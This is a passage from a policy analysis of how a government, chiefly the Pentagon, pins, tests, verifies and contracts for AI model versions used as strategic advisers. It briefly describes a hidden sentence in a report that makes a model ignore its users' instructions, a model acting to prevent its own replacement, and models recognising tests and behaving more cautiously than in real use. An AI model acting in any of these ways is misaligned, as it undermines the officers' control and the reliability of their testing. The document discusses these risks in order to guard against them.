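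Under such an arrangement, the Pentagon could pin a version of GPT and still get different answers after OpenAI adjusted a filter. Because Claude Gov's monitor could not affect an answer, Michael's fear of a change in the middle of an operation applies more to a remotely run safeguard than it did to Claude. There is no public information on how far OpenAI's safeguards can block a military user's request.

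The arrangement lets OpenAI correct a dangerous fault quickly and notice misuse that the developer of an isolated model would never learn about. A government that wants those benefits can ask OpenAI to give notice before it changes a safeguard, label every blocked or rerouted answer, and keep the previous settings available for a few weeks. Without those terms, the version number in the log identifies the adviser's model but not the safeguards that also affect its answers.

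### What a pinned version leaves open

Developer A's March version will keep leaving boarding off the list. Pinning makes this leaning easier to allow for if the officers know about it, because they can measure it once and the measurement stays accurate. But pinning may make a hidden leaning more harmful, because an adviser that gives consistent answers seems reliable.

A pinned model version keeps its security flaws as well as its leanings. Suppose somebody discovers that a sentence hidden in a shipping company's report makes the March version ignore the officers' instructions. The maker of ordinary software would send a patch, but a developer that can't patch its model has to train a replacement. The contractor could add a filter that removes such sentences, and the cell should accept it, but the adviser would then differ slightly from the one the cell approved. A pin therefore needs an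 emergency rule that lets the contractor make a security fix at once, provided it records the change and the officers repeat a short test afterward.

The version's knowledge also goes out of date. If its training data ended last autumn, it may not know that a neighboring state has since changed governments or that a shipping treaty has lapsed. Officers can supply recent documents, which works fairly well for facts but less well for judgment, because the model may interpret the new material using assumptions formed from the old. Officers also have to record which documents they attach, since different reports can lead the same version to give different advice.

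Pinning the model version also doesn't prevent changes to anything around the weights. Repeating a handful of old questions each week would catch a large change of this kind but would probably miss a small one, such as a slight rise in how often the model recommends escorts.

The supplier also decides when a pinned version is retired. An agency that pins a version and then forgets about it is in some ways worse off than one that takes every update, because it faces all the accumulated changes at once, when no one there remembers how to run the tests.

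### Keeping a version longer

The simplest remedy is to pay for more time. Makers of operating systems have long sold extended support to customers who can't move quickly, and a government could buy the same for a model. The supplier's main cost is the chips it must reserve for a version that few others still use. Amazon partly offers this through an extended access period at the end of a version's life, during which the price may rise. Extended support suits an agency that needs another six months, but it doesn't help if the developer fails or if it and the government quarrel.

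A government could instead hold the weights itself, or have a neutral third party hold a copy and release it under agreed conditions. On isolated networks, the files already sit on machines the developer can't reach, so the government mainly lacks the legal right to keep using them after the contract ends. Under White House guidance, agencies should generally not ask for weights, but that advice concerns what they need to judge bias, and continuity is a better reason to ask for them.

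Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has a conflicted strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. The article says the Pentagon needs systems it can modify and upgrade, partly to ensure that new training data don't harm them. The right to modify a model is much broader than the right to keep running it unchanged. Developers will strongly resist granting the broader right, because weights are their most valuable asset and a modified model may lack the limits they trained into it. A government that only wants to keep its AI adviser unchanged should ask for the narrower right, which it is more likely to get.

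To keep the model files itself, the agency would also need suitable chips, compatible serving software, and engineers who understand both. It would have to guard the files, since anyone who stole them could run the model without the supplier's filters.

An agency that uses an open-weight model avoids the negotiation, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the agency already holds. OpenAI released two open-weight models, both named gpt-oss, in August 2025. Nvidia, one of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, also publishes open weights. An agency that runs an open model on its own machines can keep every layer unchanged, including the serving software and the filters.

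Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, which is a serious drawback for difficult strategic advice. They also reflect their developers' leanings. The agency can retrain an open model to remove a leaning it dislikes, but its officials would then decide how cautious the adviser should be, and a minister who wanted agreement could have the model trained to agree. An unmodified open model is more useful as a fixed reference that nobody can retire. The cell could run the same thirty crises through it every year and compare its answers with those of each new closed model.

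In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value users place on particular models, research on older systems, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that a model facing replacement might act to prevent it.

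This promise is useful to governments because Anthropic can bring back a version it has kept. If investigators asked in 2030 why an adviser had recommended escorts in 2026, Anthropic could in principle run the old version again. But the company did not promise customers access to retired models. It said only that it was exploring ways to keep some of them available. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and it does not clearly cover Claude Gov, which Anthropic neither releases to the public nor builds for its own use. A national security customer that wants the same assurance should write it into the contract, along with a price for running the old version on request.

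### Thirty days from public release

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth aimed to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He acknowledged the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning that a model might not behave quite as people intend, but judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk.

There is a good case for approving new versions quickly. A year-old model may miss things that a new one would catch, such as a possible ambush when staff are planning an operation. New versions also correct known flaws that remain in a pinned version. Slow approval pushes staff toward other tools, like the official who worked at home on a personal subscription to Claude. If rivals field better models in weeks, a department that takes a year loses much of the benefit of having the leading developers in its own country.

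One reason to wait before adopting new versions is that updating quickly leaves more changes untested. Suppose the department uses three developers, each of which releases a major version every three months, for a total of 12 a year. If a team needs eight weeks to test each version's advice properly, the department needs 96 weeks of testing a year, or about two full-time teams for each subject it cares about. Testing every second release would cut that to 48 weeks. Each pinned version would then stay in use for six months, well within a twelve-month minimum life.

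So far the department hasn't come close to the 30-day target on its general portal, where ChatGPT spent months in security testing. If officials come under pressure to meet the target, they can't easily skip the security review, so they are more likely to drop the test of the model's advice. The strategy ordered benchmarks for the objectivity of models, and running those on every new version would preserve part of that test.

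The department could meet both aims if "deploy" means making a new version available without removing the old one. It could put a new model on its networks within 30 days for drafting, research and programming, where a person can check the result, and keep using the pinned version to list military options until the new one has passed its tests. Officers could also consult the new model about a crisis, with its answers marked as coming from an untested model.

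The department would have to pay to host two versions, and each developer would have to keep the old version available for some months after the new one arrives. A 30-day criterion rewards suppliers only for delivering quickly. Adding a minimum overlap of, say, six months would also reward them for leaving the department time to test.

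## Testing a replacement model and contracting for notice of changes

An agency that pins a model version eventually has to decide whether to accept the next one, and an agency that uses two developers' models has to know where their advice differs. Both need to test the advice itself. Developers publish scores for programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but a planning cell can't use those to learn whether the new version still mentions naval escorts.

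### A test for the planning cell

The officers already run thirty past crises through each version. To make this a proper test, they fix the wording of the thirty briefs and send each one many times to both the old version and the new one, starting a new conversation each time and keeping the system prompt, filters and settings the same. For each answer, they record whether the model refused any part of the request and which options from a list prepared beforehand it included. They also rate the most forceful step recommended, from 0 for a formal protest to 5 for an attack on the other state's territory, and record the answer's estimate of that step's chance of success.

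They need all four scores because a new version can match the old one on one score and differ on another. If it stops refusing but answers vaguely, its refusal score improves but it lists fewer options. If it recommends the same steps with much more confidence, the minister may accept the advice without questioning it enough.

The briefs have to stay private. Once a test is public, its questions and discussion of them end up in the text that developers train on, and the next model version may do well for that reason alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, also withholds its test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency would grade models on exclusive data.

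Past crises are also weak tests because the model may know how they ended. If the new version was trained on later histories of a crisis, it may recommend mediation because mediation worked, and the officers would wrongly conclude that it is more cautious than the old version. They can change the names and dates, or use old, unpublished exercises about invented crises.

Few offices could borrow such a test. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that only about 2 percent of studies that introduce AI benchmarks concern defense, and most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Pentagon has detailed guidelines on testing AI models, but CSIS says it has no active collection of benchmarks to go with them. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office were seeking a system to check new models against "mission-specific benchmarks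 as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

### How many answers it takes

Suppose the old version recommends force in 10 percent of its answers and the new one in 15 percent. The officers have to choose how often they will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5 percent, and how often they want to catch a real change of this size, usually 80 percent. The number of independent answers they need from each version is then roughly

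n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682. A slightly more careful formula gives 686, so the officers should plan on about 690.

| Change in how often the model does something | Answers needed from each version | Runs of thirty crises |
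|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | About 360 | 12 |
| From 10% to 15% | About 690 | 23 |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 | 77 |

A single run of the thirty crises, the cell's current practice, would catch only very large changes. Detecting even the rise from 30 to 40 percent takes twelve runs.

Running the test costs little, but scoring the answers takes time. If an officer needs three minutes per answer, scoring 1,380 answers takes 69 hours. Another model could do the first pass, though Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. The officers would have to check a sample by hand without knowing which version wrote each answer. They would also have to keep the grading model's version fixed, since a change in the grader would look like a change in the adviser.

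Running thirty crises twenty-three times each is less useful than running 690 different crises once each. The repeated runs reliably show whether the model has changed on those thirty, but if only two of the thirty involve shipping, the officers will learn little about how the new version handles a closed strait in general. When the model always gives the same answer to a brief, repeat runs add nothing. An agency with a fixed budget should usually write more briefs and run each one fewer times.

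Testing several scores also produces more false alarms. With four unrelated scores, each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. The officers can bring that chance back to about 5 percent by testing each score at 1.25 percent, but they would then need about 970 answers instead of 690. Or they can choose the most important score before they start and treat the others as hints.

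Finding no change in the test doesn't prove that the two versions are alike. If each version recommends force in 10 percent of 690 answers, the true rates could differ by about three percentage points in either direction. A test with 80 percent power also misses one in five real changes of the size it was designed to detect. The officers should give the minister this range along with the test result.

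Rare behavior is the hardest to test for, and it may matter most. If none of 690 answers recommends striking first, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent. At that rate, a government that asks the model 2,000 questions a day would get eight or nine such answers daily. Testers can improve their chances of finding the behavior by writing more briefs that might provoke it, but they have to guess which briefs would.

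### When the model recognizes the test

This arithmetic assumes the model answers a test brief as it would a real one. Test questions tend to be short and tidy, with no attachments, and a model trained on thousands of them may recognize a new one as a test. It may then answer more cautiously than it would in real use, though no one intended it to.

Suppose the new version recognizes half of the thirty briefs as tests and answers those as the old version did. A true rise from 10 to 15 percent then appears as a rise to 12.5 percent, and the officers need about 2,500 answers from each version to detect it. If the new version recognizes all thirty briefs, the officers can't detect the rise however many answers they collect.

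The best way to keep the model from recognizing a test is to make the test look like ordinary work. The officers can reuse real briefs with their headings, abbreviations and typing errors, attach the usual reports, and send them through the same account as the day's ordinary questions. They can also compare the model's test answers with its answers to real questions from the same month. If the answers are noticeably bolder in real use, they should trust the test less. Even with these steps, the model may still be able to distinguish the test from real work.

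### Checking that the service runs the promised model

Researchers have developed ways to check from outside whether a provider is still serving the weights it promised.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared a sample of answers from a service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model it was supposed to be running. If answers from different samples are less alike than answers within the same sample, by more than chance would explain, the service is running a different model or running the same model differently. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4 percent across a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights or training the model further. When they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had released.

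Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run their own trusted copy. An agency that rents a closed model can't do this, but it can save a large sample of answers on the day it approves a version and compare later answers with them. The planning cell's 690 test answers would be enough. The comparison shows whether the service has changed since March, but not whether it was running the promised model in March. Detecting a change also doesn't show that the advice is different, because a harmless change to the serving software could alter the wording of many answers without altering any recommendation.

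*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such checks work against a provider trying to avoid detection. It found that methods that look only at the text of the answers have trouble detecting subtle substitutions and swaps made on only some requests. To see why partial swaps are harder to detect, suppose the promised model recommends force 10 percent of the time and a cheaper one 40 percent. If the provider swaps models on every request, the agency needs about 30 answers to notice. If it swaps them on one request in ten, the overall rate is only 13 percent, and the agency needs about 1,800. An accidental fault that affects only some requests can be hard to detect for the same reason, as the Claude routing fault was at first.

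The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reveal much more than the word it picks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, asked services for a single word fragment at a time and averaged the reported probabilities over repeated requests. This method detected changes as small as one additional training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, and is cheap enough to run every day. But many suppliers don't report these probabilities, so an agency that wants the check has to ask for them in the contract.

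Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can issue a signed statement of which files it has loaded. This would come closest to proof, but the agency would have to trust the chip's maker, and the supplier would have to agree to use the hardware. The statement would also cover only the files the hardware loads, which may not include a contractor's system prompt.

### What federal rules require

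US rules give civilian agencies some of the access this testing needs, but give national security offices less, except where the Pentagon or the president has acted separately.

The main rule on lock-in is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. It also tells them to "pay careful attention to vendor sourcing, data portability and long-term interoperability" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*). An agency that follows this instruction should be able to take its records elsewhere and connect its software to another developer's model. But the memorandum does not apply to national security acquisitions (JD Supra, *White House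 Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*), and it covers only solicitations issued after October 1, 2025.

The neutrality rules are in M-26-04, Vought's December 2025 memorandum on disclosures, which does not bind national security systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists it as running from March 11, 2026 to December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness here because a developer is unlikely to recognize its own leanings.

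The Pentagon has since told its buyers to apply the same principles. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the department's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, wrote in a memo on October 20, 2026 that compliance was mandatory. He supplied templates for choosing which disclosures to request, writing solicitations and writing contracts. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. The memo's recipients included Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, which rely heavily on national security systems. It is unclear whether the memo applies to those systems, since the White House rule it implements does not.

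The most detailed rules on changes come from the General Services Administration (GSA). It drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in early 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version that took effect on October 19. The clause can already be used, but GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the clause's main terms on replacement. Before a contractor withdraws a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the planning cell needs eight weeks to test a version, 30 days is about half the time it needs. If another company controls the retirement, as it does whenever a reseller supplies Claude or GPT, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and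 do its best to arrange access.

Zava gives a recent example of how little time customers can have. On September 30, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI had scheduled its testing tool to shut down on the same day. A customer who had used that tool to compare the two companies' models would have had to replace the Claude model and rebuild the test at the same time.

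The clause also requires notice of some changes to a model that stays in service. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven days to disclose a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate or truthful. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so notice usually comes after the change has been made. The wording also leaves a large gap because it covers weakened guardrails, while the Pentagon complained about strengthened ones. A new filter that blocked a lawful question might count as worse performance, but the contractor would make that judgment first. An update that made the adviser somewhat readier to recommend escorts would probably not require notice.

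The June draft included stronger terms on planned changes. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft required a contractor to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model. For an emergency change, the contractor had to give immediate notice and describe how the change could be reversed. An agency can ask for the same terms in its own contract.

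The first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) barred a system from refusing to produce an analysis because of the contractor's discretionary policies. It did not require anyone to retrain a model, so the ban would have covered refusals that come from a filter or a system prompt, but not those trained into the weights. The draft also counted system prompts submitted on the government's behalf as government data, which would make it hard for a contractor to withhold its prompt as a trade secret. It required suppliers to let agencies export their conversations and documents in open formats.

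The final clause requires a record of which model handled a request, where the system makes and logs such choices, so an official would not have to discover rerouting by chance. It also requires the contractor to delete the government's data and any custom model when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that forgets to give that direction could lose the only version it had tested. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

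Two further measures do cover national security. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that a presidential memorandum of June 6, 2026 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. The testing requirement supports both hedges. The termination power could weaken the multiple-supplier hedge, because a supplier that wants to keep its contract has a reason to avoid the differences that make a second developer worth having.

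The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). A major system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, so a system serving a whole command might qualify but a tool built for eight officers would not. The framework must include testing procedures and set how long a validation lasts. The act doesn't require suppliers to give notice of changes or the Pentagon to compare a new version with the old one, though the framework could include both.

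| Rule | What it offers the two hedges | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Portability and less lock-in | Exempt |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Disclosures and neutrality | Encouraged, not bound |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Access to successors, notice of some changes, the government's own tests | Only if the contract includes it |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Testing and verification | Bound |
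| Defense act, section 1533 | Assessment of major systems by January 2028 | Bound, within the Pentagon |

GSA didn't write the 2025 prototype agreements, so its clause would apply to that work only if the Pentagon negotiated it in.

### The order for "model objectivity" benchmarks

In his January 2026 strategy, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He also told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion within 90 days", a deadline that fell on April 9. The department does not appear to have published any. GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* still lists objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models, and Tenaglia's templates ask suppliers for documents rather than setting a test.

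Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought 90 days was unrealistic. He agreed that the military needs accurate answers, but asked what objectivity would mean in "assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". He was right to ask, and the question can be partly answered.

Adversaries' intentions eventually become clear, so an agency can score a model's forecasts of them. Suppose ten states each close a waterway and six reopen theirs within a month. A model that gave each a 60 percent chance of reopening has an average squared error of 0.24, while one that gave each 80 percent has 0.28. The lower score is better, and the agency can compare the two without deciding which model is more ideological. It can also swap the two countries' names in a brief and see whether the advice changes. A difference may reveal a leaning, though it may also be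 sound strategy. The agency can measure omissions too, if people who disagree about policy first agree on which options a competent paper would include.

Targeting priorities are different, because they depend on how much risk to civilians, to soldiers and of a wider war a government will accept. Whoever writes the answer key for a benchmark of these priorities decides how cautious the AI adviser should be. If the Pentagon then buys only models that match the key, its own leaning replaces the developer's. Having multiple suppliers would also offer less protection, because they would all train their models toward the same key.

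Civil liberties lawyers raised a similar objection to GSA's clause. The final version dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change because she considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that this could be code for officials deciding which content is ideological and refusing to work with a company over it (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left some room for political pressure, but less than earlier drafts.

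The government can fairly reply that ministers, unlike developers, answer to voters, so it may decide how much risk its advisers should accept. It can do so openly by writing the instruction into the system prompt, where a later official can read it. A preference hidden in a purchasing benchmark is much harder to find, especially since GSA's drafts let the government keep its tests and methods secret. President Trump's 2025 order on neutrality allows this kind of openness. As Harper quotes it, the order bars developers from building partisan judgments into a model unless the user prompts for them or the judgments are "readily accessible to the end user".

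The strategy's wording gives reason to doubt that the Pentagon would apply its benchmark evenly, because the only ideology the strategy names is diversity, equity and inclusion. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth announced Grok's arrival on Pentagon networks the same day the department unveiled the strategy, despite the model's reputation for a partisan slant. Running an objectivity benchmark on Grok with the instructions xAI gave it in July 2025 would be one way to check the benchmark. If Grok passed, the benchmark would be measuring agreement with the buyer rather than objectivity.

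An agency would do better to use the benchmark to describe models than to exclude them. It could reject a model for factual errors or poor forecasts, but only record that another is slow to propose force. The planning cell can work with a cautious model if it knows the model is cautious and has a bolder one to compare it with.

### What officials said about vetting in 2025

The Pentagon said very little about whether it had tested the four companies' models before making its 2025 awards. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official answered several questions on the subject with one statement, which said the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping and was using risk management practices throughout. The official declined to elaborate. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.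 Anthropic said it did rigorous safety testing and held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but gave no details of any testing with the department. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its work, not whether its model leaves options off a list.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI center, called the answer a missed opportunity. He wanted officials to say plainly that they would work with each company on its testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had shared their weights, which would let the government do much more testing of its own. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of the companies' risk forecasts, argued that proper testing takes longer than the awards did, and pointed out that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. She cited Grok's praise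 of Hitler that July as proof that a company can push a model toward a particular view.

These were prototype agreements, though, and a buyer can reasonably sign first and test before anyone relies on the product. Khlaaf herself accepted that some experimental contracts may not need a full assessment. The order matters less than whether the testing took place and what it covered. Little public information exists on either point before the court case over Claude, where the evidence described extensive testing of each new version.

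The department may also lack the staff to run tests. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO, though it leaves much of the checking to the military services. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, doubt that the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. Better contracts would help with the data, but testing would still require staff.

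### Contract terms for both hedges

An agency could ask every supplier for the following terms, whichever federal rules apply to it:

1. Every answer carries the exact model version, along with a code that changes whenever anyone edits the system prompt, filters or settings.
2. The supplier gives 30 days' notice before any planned change to these or to the serving software, including changes that make the model refuse more. For an emergency fix, it gives notice the same day and keeps the previous configuration available.
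3. The old and new versions run side by side for at least 90 days. A reseller must get the same promise from the developer.
4. The agency may run its own tests on the live system, as often as it needs and at an agreed price. The supplier may not train on the questions or study them, and must report next-word probabilities where the model can produce them.
5. The agency may compare the model with competitors' models and share the results with other agencies.
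6. The supplier names the developer of every model it provides and discloses any substantial training on another company's model, so that the agency doesn't buy the same leanings twice.
7. The agency can export its prompts, answers and test records in an open format before the supplier deletes anything.
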